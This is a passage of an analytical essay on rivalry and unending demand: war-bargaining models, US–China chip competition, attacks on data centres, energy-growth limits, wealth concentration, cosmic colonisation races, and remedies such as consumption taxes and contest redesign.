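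Drexler accepts that concern for status limits how far abundance can align countries' goals. He expects great wealth to reduce this problem, since everyone can live well even if some remain far richer than others, but he writes that the wish for power over other people "remains problematic". He also maintains that countries could make themselves secure even against a rival with far more resources, though he says a full defence of that claim is beyond the scope of his article. The claim is important because computing power helps to win wars.

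### Why a deal usually beats a war

Wars destroy things, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war would have produced. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why leaders who understand this still fight. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war that would cost each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 40 to either side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between 40 and 60. In general, if country A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost A a fraction *a* of the prize and B a fraction *b*, both sides prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

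*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

Leaders can miss such a deal because each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Before their war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about the strength of its own army, but Russia had no reason to believe its claims, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it. In the example, a deal is still possible when both sides are somewhat overconfident. If both put their chances at 60 per cent, each demands at least 50, and only an equal split satisfies both. If both are more confident than that, no split does.

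Greater wealth does not necessarily make it easier for countries to reach a deal that avoids war. If the prize grows from 100 to 10,000 and war still costs each of two evenly matched sides 10, the splits both would accept run only from 4,990 to 5,010, a tiny fraction of the prize. If war instead costs each side a tenth of the prize, the range is the same proportion of the prize as before. Abundance makes war less attractive mainly when countries would lose things they are not fighting over. Two rich countries disputing a small island could lose much more than the island, whereas two countries competing for control of the technology that will make them rich are disputing most of what they stand to gain.

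### When a rival's loss counts as a gain

Now suppose that each side also minds what the other has, and counts every unit in its rival's hands as a loss worth *k* units of its own. With the same prize, odds and costs, the smallest share that either will accept instead of fighting is

(40 + 60*k*) / (1 + *k*).

When *k* is zero, the smallest share a side will accept is 40, as before. When *k* is a half, it rises to about 47, so the acceptable splits run from 47 to 53. When *k* is 1, each side cares only about the gap between them, and the only acceptable split is 50 each.

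The same happens if each side values only its share of the combined total. A war that destroyed a fifth of everything, in equal proportion on both sides, would leave their expected shares unchanged, so neither would count the destruction as a loss. If the war hurt A more than B, B would gain exactly the share that A lost. The one acceptable split would move in B's favour, but the range of acceptable splits would be no wider. The two sides could still agree to that split, but the slightest overconfidence on either side would prevent a deal.

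Leaders' dislike of gambling can restore some of the margin. Fearon notes that even if war cost nothing, leaders who would rather have half for certain than an even chance of all or nothing would still prefer a range of deals to fighting. If each leader would be equally happy with a certain quarter of the total or that gamble, both would prefer any split between 25 and 75 percent to a decisive war. This doesn't help with conflicts that wear both sides down without eliminating either, such as a long campaign of sabotage, because they are much less of a gamble.

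Scholars of international relations have long argued about how much states care about relative gains. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, the political scientist Joseph Grieco took the realist side, arguing that liberal theorists had misunderstood why the absence of a world government discourages states from cooperating. Realists think states worry about a partner gaining more than they do, because no higher authority would protect them if a stronger partner turned on them. Liberals reply that states can cooperate for mutual benefit, and that international institutions help them do so.

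*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post by an international relations scholar, argues that this debate confuses causes with effects. It recounts Robert Powell's argument from the 1990s that how much states care about relative gains depends on how secure they are. A state that a stronger neighbour could conquer has to watch the gap between them, while one that nobody could successfully attack can ignore it. If Powell is right, *k* varies with a country's security rather than being a fixed trait. Better defences would lower it, and a technology that let a small lead turn into domination would raise it.

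The number of rivals also matters. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more states. If two of ten equal countries make a deal that benefits both, they move ahead of the other eight, and a country that refused would fall behind any that accepted.

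Computing power may be close to the two-state case. In *The Great AI Game*, a policy analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) describes AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, because he thinks better models and more computing power will help decide which of them dominates. No other country can realistically secure every layer of the technology, from chips to models, so the rest can only choose whom to depend on, and they can get by with models that are good enough for their purposes. But Späth also observes that freely available models have regularly caught up with the leading ones within months. If that continues, it is less clear that being first would settle anything, even between the United States and China.

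### First place and sudden shifts in power

Two countries cannot share first place. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle lead to war, but doubts that many exist. The winner can compensate the loser with money or concessions on other issues, or the two sides can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Compensation is less effective when the rivals want rank for its own sake, because it doesn't change who is first.

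Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that even an indivisible prize doesn't explain war by itself. Suppose that first place is worth 100, that each side has an even chance of winning it, and that war would destroy a fifth of its value. Fighting is then worth 40 to each side, while tossing a coin for the prize is worth 50. But the loser of the toss gets nothing, and can still get 40 on average by fighting. Both sides would prefer a binding toss to war, but no court can enforce the result. Powell concludes that the real obstacle to peace is a commitment problem, meaning that at least one side would have reason to break a deal that both prefer to war.

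Rapid changes in power create the same problem. Suppose a country expects its rival's chance of winning a war to jump by *D* before they next bargain, and war would destroy a fraction *d* of what they are disputing. If leaders care enough about the future, Powell finds that the declining country prefers to fight at once when

*D*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war would destroy a fifth of the resources in dispute, a jump of more than 25 percentage points in the rising country's chances of winning is enough to start one. The rising country would promise to be generous later, but once stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise. If its chances rose by the same amount over many years, it could make a series of smaller concessions, and no single increase would be large enough to start a war.

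This considerably weakens Drexler's argument, because the technology that would multiply wealth a thousandfold could also produce such a jump. A country that expected AI to give a rival overwhelming military superiority within a year might attack even if it did not care about rank. A promise to share the coming abundance would not reassure it, because the rival could later break the promise.

An advantage to striking first also makes peace harder to maintain. In the example with a prize of 100 and costs of 10 each, suppose that whoever attacks first wins 65 per cent of the time. Each side can then expect 55 from attacking first, so each needs at least 55 to accept peace, and a prize of 100 can't provide that for both. Fearon found no sign that European leaders reasoned in quite this way even in July 1914, when they greatly overrated the benefits of attacking. He thinks such advantages usually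 add to other causes of war instead of starting wars by themselves.

States at peace can still spend a great deal on preparing for war. Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models two states that repeatedly decide how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter attacks and also help the states get their way in other disputes. The states can agree to arm less, but only to the point where one of them would do better by going to war. Such states would keep buying weapons, and presumably the computing power that goes with them, through a long peace.

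### Do states fight for status?

Some wars may have more to do with rank than with territory or safety. *Status Deficits and War* (Renshon 2016) measured states' standing by their position in an international network. It found that states with a status deficit, meaning less recognition than their material power would suggest, were more likely to start wars and smaller military disputes. Deficits mattered most within the group of countries that a state compares itself with, much as Card and colleagues found that workers minded their rank within their own department. The study also found that starting a conflict, and winning one, raised a state's status over the following five and ten years.

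Ward (2020), in *Status from fighting?*, disputes the last finding. Renshon had controlled for material power but assumed that its effect on changes in diplomatic rank was linear, which it is not. When Ward corrected for this, the apparent benefit of starting a dispute disappeared and the benefit of winning one shrank. The link between status deficits and aggression remains, since leaders might fight for status even if fighting doesn't bring it. But countries with more power than recognition have often recently grown stronger, which gives them other reasons to come into conflict with their neighbours, including the commitment problem that Powell describes. A correlation across countries can't easily separate these reasons from a desire for status.

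Renshon's work also addresses whom such states attack. An H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his book *Fighting for Status* summarises his argument that states gain the most status by exceeding expectations, which leads them to pick on less powerful opponents. If he is right, the desire for rank is a poor explanation for a direct war between the United States and China, though it could encourage either to make a show of strength against a weaker country. It could also lead them to spend heavily on having the best model or the largest data centre, without intending to attack anyone.

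### Keeping chips from a rival

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, though it has loosened and tightened the rules several times. The policy costs American companies sales, so a country interested only in its own gains from trade would not adopt it. Suppose a sale would bring the seller's country 10 units of benefit and the buyer's country 30. The seller's government should refuse the sale if it counts each unit its rival gains as a loss to itself of more than a third of a unit.

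American officials have described their aim for advanced chips in relative terms. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the country could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". No fixed quantity of chips meets that aim, because whatever one country adds, the other needs to add too.

American leaders may want more computing power than their rivals for security rather than for rank itself. Computing power is useful in war, and its military value depends on what the enemy has, which makes it a positional good in Brighouse and Swift's sense even for a government that doesn't care about prestige. Späth reports that the Pentagon's Maven system, which runs partly on Anthropic's Claude, helped planners choose more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours at the start of the 2026 war. A defence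 that no amount of enemy computing power could overcome would reassure a government that feared an attack, but a government that wanted to be first would keep buying chips. Nobody has such a defence, so the two motives currently lead to the same policy.

China has also begun to hold back technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licences for open-source exports. Foreigners could still use restricted models through websites and apps. A government that wanted only the biggest possible lead would allow less access. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, and China also gains influence when other countries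 build on its models.

In September 2026 the United States also announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel can keep one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It helps much less with learning how close a rival is to a breakthrough, because each government has reason to hide a lead or exaggerate one, as Japan and Russia did before 1904. Treaties limiting the competition itself would have to solve that problem too.

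### Sabotage and drone strikes

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no state would let a rival achieve dominance through AI. If a state came close, others would sabotage its projects, first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and thought fear of sabotage would deter states from seeking dominance.

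The analogy to nuclear deterrence has weaknesses. Deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds and relies on guesses about what happens inside its laboratories. A government could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide their data centres and speed up their work.

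Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on sabotage being relatively easy, which makes the threat believable. But when each side loses less by fighting, fewer deals are better for both than fighting. If a round of sabotage loses each side 1 instead of 10, the acceptable splits in Fearon's example range only from 49 to 51. Under Powell's condition, an attack that destroyed 2 per cent of the prize would be worthwhile if it prevented a shift in power of little more than 2 percentage points. That calculation assumes sabotage would settle the matter, but it would usually only delay the rival and might provoke a much more destructive war.

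Iran has already attacked data centres, though not over computing power. On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). About 60 of its cloud services in the region were disrupted, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain signal a new kind of war*, reports that the outages affected banking and payments.

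RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by researchers at a British defence think tank, calls the strikes the first physical attacks on public cloud infrastructure. It suggests that Iran wanted to raise the cost of the war for the Gulf states and American technology companies, disrupt daily life, and find out how much the facilities supported enemy forces. Iran probably didn't know whether the American or Israeli military was using them. None of these motives involves overtaking anyone in AI. Iran attacked computing facilities because they were valuable to its enemies and their allies and within range of its drones, just as it might have attacked a port.

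The strikes also show how hard it would be to stop a rival's AI programme by bombing data centres. Amazon advised its customers to move their work out of the region, and cloud companies can shift much of what they run from one country to another. An attacker trying to prevent a breakthrough would therefore have to hit many sites at once, or keep hitting them. The more computing power the world has, the more places the work can move to. But as armies rely more on commercial data centres, more of those places become military targets, whether or not anyone is competing to own the largest data centre.

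## How long could rival demand keep growing?

Companies and governments could keep adding computing power for a long time before they ran out of energy to run it. People use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which happens to be about 2 × 10¹³ times as much. If energy use grows by a fraction *g* each year, it reaches *M* times its present level after

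*t* = ln *M* / ln(1 + *g*)

years. At 3 per cent a year, humanity would need the Sun's whole output in about 1,040 years. At 30 per cent, it would need it in about 117.

Growth on Earth would reach limits much sooner. The sunlight that strikes the planet carries nearly 9,000 times the energy people use, and energy use growing at 3 per cent a year would reach that level in about 300 years. Energy from nuclear fusion or from space would add heat to the planet. If these sources supplied the same 3 per cent growth, after about 140 years their waste heat would warm the Earth about as strongly as the carbon dioxide people have added to the air does now. To keep increasing their energy use, people would have to move machines off the planet.

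More efficient machines would delay the limit less than one might expect. If every machine did the same work with a thousandth of the energy, growth of 3 per cent a year would cancel the saving in 234 years, and growth of 30 per cent a year would cancel it in 26. Rivals in a contest, like the bitcoin miners, might save no energy.

Other stars hold far more energy, but nobody can reach them faster than light. A civilisation that spreads in all directions at nearly that speed reaches a volume proportional to the cube of the time since it set out. After *t* years, that volume grows by at most a fraction 3/*t* a year, which is 3 per cent after a century and 0.3 per cent after a thousand years. The total is also finite. Lovre's *If the stars were given out today* uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that Earth's descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies. Rapid growth in energy use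 must therefore end within centuries, though slow growth could continue for billions of years.

### Growth that needs no rivals

Suppose 99 per cent of people decide, as Keynes hoped, that they have enough, and their energy use stops rising. The other 1 per cent increase theirs by 3 per cent a year. After 156 years, this minority uses as much energy as everyone else put together. It needs the Sun's whole output after about 1,190 years, only 156 years later than if everyone's use had kept growing at that rate. This growth doesn't require anyone to care about rank. It continues because the people who keep increasing their use come to account for most of the total. The evolutionary argument against Bostrom's utopia relies on a similar kind of selection, but in this example nobody has to reproduce.

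In December 2025 Philip Trammell, the economist who objected to Imas's forecast, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied similar reasoning to wealth in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that, without strong redistribution, wealth becomes ever more concentrated. They think he was wrong about the past, because machines have needed workers. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich bought more machines, each new one earned less and wages rose. But once AI and robots can do all the work, they argue, owners can reinvest what they earn without driving down their returns as much.

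Take a group with 1 per cent of all wealth whose fortune grows by 10 per cent a year, while everyone else's grows by 8 per cent. The group overtakes the rest when

(1.10 / 1.08)*ᵗ* = 99,

which takes about 250 years. By then the others are more than 200 million times richer than when they started. If energy use rose in step with wealth, the two fortunes together would need the Sun's whole output after roughly 370 years, when the small group would own about nine-tenths of everything.

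The argument depends on wealth growing faster for some people than for others. Trammell and Patel say that if everyone faced the same taxes, suffered no shocks, saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a high level. They suggest an income Gini coefficient of 0.95, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person gets everything. The highest on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect inequality to rise above 0.95 because the rich tend to save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to small investors.

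Attitudes to risk also matter. If a bet doubles the stake 60 per cent of the time and otherwise loses it, an investor who always stakes a fifth of their fortune, as the Kelly rule prescribes, gains about 2 per cent per bet in the long run. One who stakes a twentieth gains 0.9 per cent, and one who stakes half loses about 3 per cent per bet, even though the odds are favourable. Trammell and Patel therefore expect the future to belong to people who start rich, save patiently, invest roughly by the Kelly rule and can bind their heirs to do the same. A family that saves out of concern for its great-grandchildren would do as well as one that saves to outrank others.

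Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that such growth lasts only if an extra machine always earns enough to cover its loss of value and to reward savers for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year. The condition fails if a shortage of something else, such as land, makes further machines less useful. Rapid progress also makes machines obsolete sooner. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips depreciate by 30 per cent a year, so a chip would have to earn at least a third of its value annually to be worth buying. This is a strong objection to endless growth but a weaker one to selection, because the most patient savers keep buying after falling returns have led others to stop.

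Goldstein and Salib (*Liberalism Forever*, 2026) doubt that early owners would stay dominant, noting that neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its global market today. Markets move resources to whoever values them most, regardless of who owned them first. But markets also let patient savers accumulate resources by buying what other people sell.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but he finds it absurd to assume that humans rather than AI systems will own the capital and that everybody will respect property rights indefinitely and on any scale. If AI systems could own property, he argues, they would earn the best returns and end up with all of it. This is a reason to doubt that human families would be the winners, but it doesn't show that selection would stop, and AI systems with no living expenses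 might save even more.

### Racing for empty space

Selection could also favour waste. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models colonists who land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up its resources and then launch probes towards other oases. Nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so each belongs to whoever arrives first.

Suppose one colony launches 1,000 probes and one in a hundred survives the journey, so it founds ten new colonies. Another colony uses ten times as many resources on each probe to make it faster. It launches only 100, with the same chance of survival, and founds one. The fast colonists don't multiply, but they always reach the empty oases first. Hanson shows that as long as more than one probe from each oasis at the front survives on average, some colonists can pull ahead by launching fewer, faster probes. The process settles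 only when the average falls to one.

Near the speed of light, a small increase in speed takes a lot of energy. A probe travelling at 99.9 per cent of light speed has about three and a half times the kinetic energy of one travelling at 99 per cent. It would reach the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, about 23,000 years sooner. If only arriving first matters, such a race could absorb almost any amount of energy.

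Yet in Hanson's model, colonists don't use up everything. Those who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of staying to extract resources slowly, so they leave vast resources unused. The model's result also depends on colonists' values varying enough, and the process lasting long enough, for selection to work. *Space races*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that settlers who make very long journeys go through few generations, so selection has fewer chances to act.

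The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this race in a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*. Colonists who want to use what they settle would all prefer to race more slowly, so they have a reason to reach an agreement. His harder case is an agent he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would have no reason to slow down, and would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster.

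In many contests, agents with better goals can copy ruthless rivals' methods and then use the winnings differently. This doesn't work against locusts if the method needed to win destroys what is won. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require people to prevent or constrain such agents, but he also fears the amount of control this would take. He doesn't know how large the locusts' advantage would be, and it may be small if every probe can get close to light speed and defending a galaxy is easier than invading it. A commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defenders would have the advantage, and put the expected loss from ignoring locusts at about 20 per cent of the future's value.

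### Agreements, cheap wants and shared projects

Agents much more capable than people might avoid most of this waste by agreement. But an agreement would be hard to enforce across space, since a neighbouring galaxy might not learn of a violation for millions of years. In *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes putting a superintelligent guard on every probe to block launches that break rules against wasteful racing. Forethought admits that this could lock in bad rules, and that a bug shared by identical guards could endanger every settlement at once.

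Rivalry might also fade because people's selfish wants take few resources to satisfy. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* assumes that food, shelter and luxuries bring steeply diminishing returns, so very rich people would soon have wealth left over. Goldstein and Salib are more doubtful, because someone whose satisfaction approaches a limit without reaching it would still prefer a little more, and a growing population could leave each person with much less than total wealth would suggest.

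Shared projects could absorb the surplus. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy and can fill it either with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Per unit of resources, each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good, and nobody cares about anyone else's simulations.

In one example, a million people each control a galaxy. Each person values any galaxy of civilisations at 1 and a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000. If they act alone, everyone chooses simulations and gets 1,000. If they all agree to fund civilisations, everyone gets 1,000,000. The agreement benefits its members only if more than a thousand people take part, and each member has a reason to cheat, because someone who used their own galaxy for simulations while everyone else kept the agreement would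 get 1,000,999. Forethought thinks governments with the power to tax are the most likely solution, and finds voluntary contracts surprisingly hard to make work.

Even a perfect agreement may not change spending much. Some people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on each kind of good, like the household in the earlier example that split its surplus between art and status. They would not spend more on shared projects just because those projects became more effective. Where the agreement did end the rivalry, demand would continue, because the million people would still use every star they owned.

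### Who gets the galaxies?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In this scenario, the United States and China slow AI development together and delay superintelligence until 2040. By 2035 each person receives a yearly dividend of $1.6 million, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. An epilogue and a supplement discuss how to divide up the galaxies, including by auction. People can trade their claims for wealth on Earth, so those who were rich beforehand could end up owning most of space permanently.

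Dividing 20 billion galaxies equally among 8 billion people would give each person two and a half galaxies, with about 250 billion stars. A person with a thousandth of an equal share would still own 250 million stars. Mowshowitz, replying to Trammell and Patel, asks what anybody would do with Andromeda. He would happily accept freedom from ageing and a thousand times his present wealth while others owned galaxies. According to Mowshowitz, Patel disagrees and finds it hard to justify leaving galaxies to the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page, even if everyone else had $10 million a year.

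People could care about their share of resources for reasons other than envy. If minds could run on computers, having more energy would let a person live longer, and the owner of a thousand galaxies could live roughly a thousand times as long as the owner of one. Galaxies are in fixed supply, so extra years for one person would mean fewer for another. Large holdings could also give their owners power over other people, which Mowshowitz considers the best argument against inequality. And if shares became permanent on a certain date, people would have a strong reason to grab wealth before then and to resist safety measures that slowed them down.

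Today's property rights may not last anyway. *On owning galaxies* argues that expecting them to survive the arrival of superintelligence shows a lack of imagination. One commenter replied that their survival isn't obvious but is one of many possible scenarios, because AI might faithfully follow rules that its makers wrote without planning to redistribute wealth.

### Four sources of unending demand

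The galaxy dispute mixes several reasons why demand might never settle, and they respond to different remedies.

| Source of demand | What could stop it before the physical limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rank: people want to be ahead of others | Competing through cheap badges, praise or games | Rivals can get ahead only by buying or taking from one another |
| Security: states or groups fear stronger rivals | A defence that works even against a much larger opponent | Any gain for one side is a loss for another, so fear may grow |
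| Selection: those who expand come to own most | A limit that binds everyone, including newcomers | Patient owners keep buying from those who spend |
| Goals that can always use more, such as finding larger primes | A change of goal | Owners try to get more from the same resources |

Security concerns push each party to keep up with the fastest-growing one. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of an American economy growing by 150 per cent a year and a Chinese one growing by 100 per cent. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large as the Chinese one after ten years. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* expects that everybody with self-replicating industry would have to expand as fast as possible or fall dangerously behind. Governments that would happily stop expanding their economies could therefore feel unable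 to, whereas people competing for rank risk only disappointment if they drop out.

Selection can turn a rare motive into a common one. If one group in a thousand has a goal that can always use more resources, and its resources grow 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, as in the example of the two fortunes, it will own half of everything after about 375 years. Persuading the other 999 groups to live modestly would make this happen sooner. To stop the group, the others would have to limit its growth or grow faster than it does.

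When growth slows, owning land, sunlight and raw materials would matter more than owning machines. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5 per cent of world income today, and presume this share would approach 100 per cent once robot factories and solar panels covered the world. People would then compete mainly for scarcity rents, but they could still gain from cooperation. In Goldstein and Salib's example, one civilisation specialises in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers. Both benefit from trading because each year of delay puts more of the expanding universe out of reach.

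## Can competition for standing be made cheaper or capped?

Rivals who would all gain by spending less can compete over something cheaper, have a government tax their spending, change the rules of the contest or agree on a limit. These approaches have had mixed results so far, mostly because people who still want to get ahead tend to find something else to spend on.

### More ladders to climb

A single ranking has only one first place, but people can create more rankings. In *Polycentric status contests* (2026), Vlad Tarko accepts Hirsch and Frank's argument that rivalry over positional goods becomes more prominent as societies grow richer. He then models how suppliers respond when the price of such goods changes, and predicts that markets will tend to split the worst status hierarchies into competing ones, eliminate some positional goods, and turn the most damaging rivalries into more beneficial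 contests for prestige. He argues that governments often prop up a single hierarchy instead.

Splitting competition for standing into many contests helps because people need not all care about the same thing. If one neighbour prides herself on her cooking and another on his running, both can be ahead in what matters to them. Crooked Timber's *Class, Flatus, Parties* (2006) argues that positions on any one scale may be fixed, but "there is no limit to the possible forms of excellence". The philosopher Hyunseop Kim argues in *Is luxury tax justifiable?* (2022) that wealth is an especially bad basis for esteem because it ranks everybody on one scale, from richest to poorest.

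Whether more rankings save resources depends on who enters them. Tullock's lottery contest gives these figures for ten equally matched people.

| Prizes | Who competes | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| One worth 100 | All ten | 90 |
| Five worth 20 each | Two for each prize | 50 |
| Five worth 20 each | All ten for every prize | 90 |
| Five worth 100 each | Two for each prize | 250 |

Splitting the prize saves 40 if people keep to their own contests, but nothing if everyone enters all of them. New rankings can also create additional esteem, as in the bottom row. The ten people are then much better off, since they win 500 in total instead of 100, but they use nearly three times as many resources.

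Competition for money, military force and computing power is hard to split into separate contests, because whoever has the most can enter all of them. A person who stops comparing incomes and takes up chess will still lose the coastal house to a richer bidder. A country that takes pride in its films still needs an army if its neighbour has one. An AI developer could aim to be the best at designing proteins, but a rival with ten times the computing power could move into that field once it became valuable enough. Tarko's prediction therefore seems most plausible for comparative goods such as cars and watches, where rank depends mostly on people's opinions.

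If people will compete anyway, it matters what their competition produces. *Efficient status seeking* (Congleton, 1989) compares status games by their effects on people who aren't playing. Two climbers racing to the highest peak do little for anyone else, whereas scientists competing for prestige produce knowledge. Congleton thinks societies tend to move towards the more useful games, partly because outsiders suppress games that harm them, as they did with duelling and the most destructive potlatches (feasts at which hosts gave away or destroyed property to outdo one another). Players also often prefer games that give them something besides rank, such as charity balls. Governments can help by funding prizes and honours for useful work.

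Congleton's mechanism is weakest when almost everyone is competing. Few people are outside a society-wide contest for wealth, and those who drop out lose income as well as rank. The race for computing power does have outsiders, including the American towns that voted against data centres, but so far they have mostly influenced where companies build.

### Taxing the race

Frank's remedy is a progressive tax on what each family consumes. He explains in Ethos' *Using the Tax System to Create New Resources Out of Thin Air* (2010) that families would report their income and savings and pay tax on the difference, after a large deduction. With a $30,000 deduction, a family that earned $50,000 and saved $5,000 would have $15,000 of taxable consumption and pay $1,500 at a starting rate of 10 per cent. The rate would rise steeply for big spenders.

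A rich family planning to add a $2 million wing to its mansion would have to pay $4 million for it at a top tax rate of 100 per cent, so it might build a $1 million wing instead and pay $1 million in tax. Other rich families would do the same, so the smaller wing would impress people as much as the larger one would have. The family would spend the same $2 million as it would without the tax, but half of it would go to the government instead of into building work.

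In the worked example of status spending, suppose the government taxes status goods at 100 per cent and returns the money to everyone in equal shares. When productivity *w* is 200, the tax reduces the share of time people work from 0.204 to 0.116 and output per person from 40.8 units to 23.1. Everyone is better off because they have more free time and the same standing. But the tax doesn't stop output from growing with productivity. If productivity rises another tenfold, output per person rises to 223 units.

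Once machines do all the work, the same tax has no effect if status is the only thing people still want, because each household gets its tax payment back and has nothing else to spend it on. The tax works only if people also want other things. For example, households that care three times as much about art as about status would cut the share of their surplus going to status from a quarter to a seventh.

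Frank expects the tax to shift spending mainly from consumption to investment, which would make incomes grow faster. That is an advantage if the aim is to stop families wasting money on mansions, but total demand for steel and electricity would not necessarily fall. Building data centres is investment, so the tax would not apply to the competition for computing power and might increase the savings available to fund it.

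In *Assume the Positional* (2006), Kashdan and Klein accept that positional scarcity is real but think Frank exaggerates the need for a government solution. Frank assumes that leisure and government activity are much less positional than the things he wants to tax, and that people will not find voluntary ways to limit the waste. Kashdan and Klein call both assumptions shaky and say that anyone proposing coercion bears the burden of proof. In surveys, people compare houses much more than holidays, which supports Frank on leisure. Their objection is stronger for government activity, since governments could spend the tax revenue on weapons or prestige projects.

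Frank's *Are Positional Externalities Different?* discusses coercion using John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Job candidates who spend money to impress employers might all welcome a collective limit on that spending, but negotiating one privately is usually impractical. The case for a state limit then depends largely on whether falling behind counts as a harm, which is easier to accept for a candidate who loses a job than for a homeowner who envies a neighbor's extension.

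Kim's objection is more practical. Taxing one positional good may lead people to buy a more wasteful one. Parents facing a tax on expensive schools might buy their children an advantage some other way, and the children would learn less. In 1990 the United States put a 10 per cent tax on expensive cars, boats, aircraft, jewellery and furs, and Congress repealed part of it three years later. Kim also points out that rich buyers pay for new products that later become cheap, as happened with indoor toilets and personal computers. This benefit would presumably shrink once AI could design and build new products at little cost.

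*Diamonds Are a Government's Best Friend* (Ng, 1987) went further than Frank, arguing that a tax on some goods would impose no burden. Suppose that a man wants to give his wife a $10,000 diamond because it costs $10,000. If the government imposes a tax of 100 per cent, he buys a stone worth $5,000 and pays $5,000 in tax. The gift still cost $10,000, so the couple are as happy as before, but the government has gained $5,000 and miners have dug up a smaller stone. With a tax of 900 per cent, the stone would be worth $1,000. *Bling Bling Taxation and the Fiscal Virtues of Hip Hop* (Engström, 2010) extended the model and found that governments should heavily subsidise goods that go well with diamonds, such as hip hop music, since the subsidy would encourage people to buy more diamonds, which can be taxed without imposing a burden.

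Kim doubts that anyone values the price itself. If Americans paid $100,000 for a Porsche that cost $50,000 in Europe, they would smuggle in untaxed ones, and people would pity anyone who was proud of a tax receipt. This is a good objection, but a milder version of Ng's result survives. If nobody can avoid the tax, everyone who would have bought a Ferrari buys a Porsche, and everyone who would have bought a Porsche buys something cheaper. The buyers' cars still rank in the same order, so those who care mainly about that order lose little. Smuggling would change the order by letting some people keep their Ferraris while the rest traded down.

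### Rules that reward something else

The organisers of a contest can often change what it rewards. To end the trading race, Cramton and colleagues propose that exchanges stop handling orders one at a time and instead collect them for, say, a tenth of a second, then match them all at a single price. A firm that received news 10 millionths of a second before its rivals would then benefit only if the news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before a batch closed, which would happen about one time in 10,000. If it arrived earlier, firms would have to compete on price. But exchanges decide their own rules, and this change would mean giving up much of what they sell, since modern stock exchanges make their money from data and speed rather than trading fees, according to a summary of one of Budish's talks published by a16z crypto.

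Schools and employers can reduce competition by ranking people less finely. Xiao works out when this helps. Suppose the value *v* that students place on rank is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and rank itself runs from 0 (bottom) to 1 (top). If a school ranks everyone by effort, each student finishes at rank *v* and puts in effort worth *v*² / 2. A student with *v* = 0.6 gets a rank worth 0.36, puts in effort worth 0.18 and is left with 0.18. If the school assigned ranks by lottery instead, the same student could expect a rank of 0.5, worth 0.30, for no effort. Every student with *v* between 0 and 1 prefers the lottery, and a student with *v* = 1 is indifferent.

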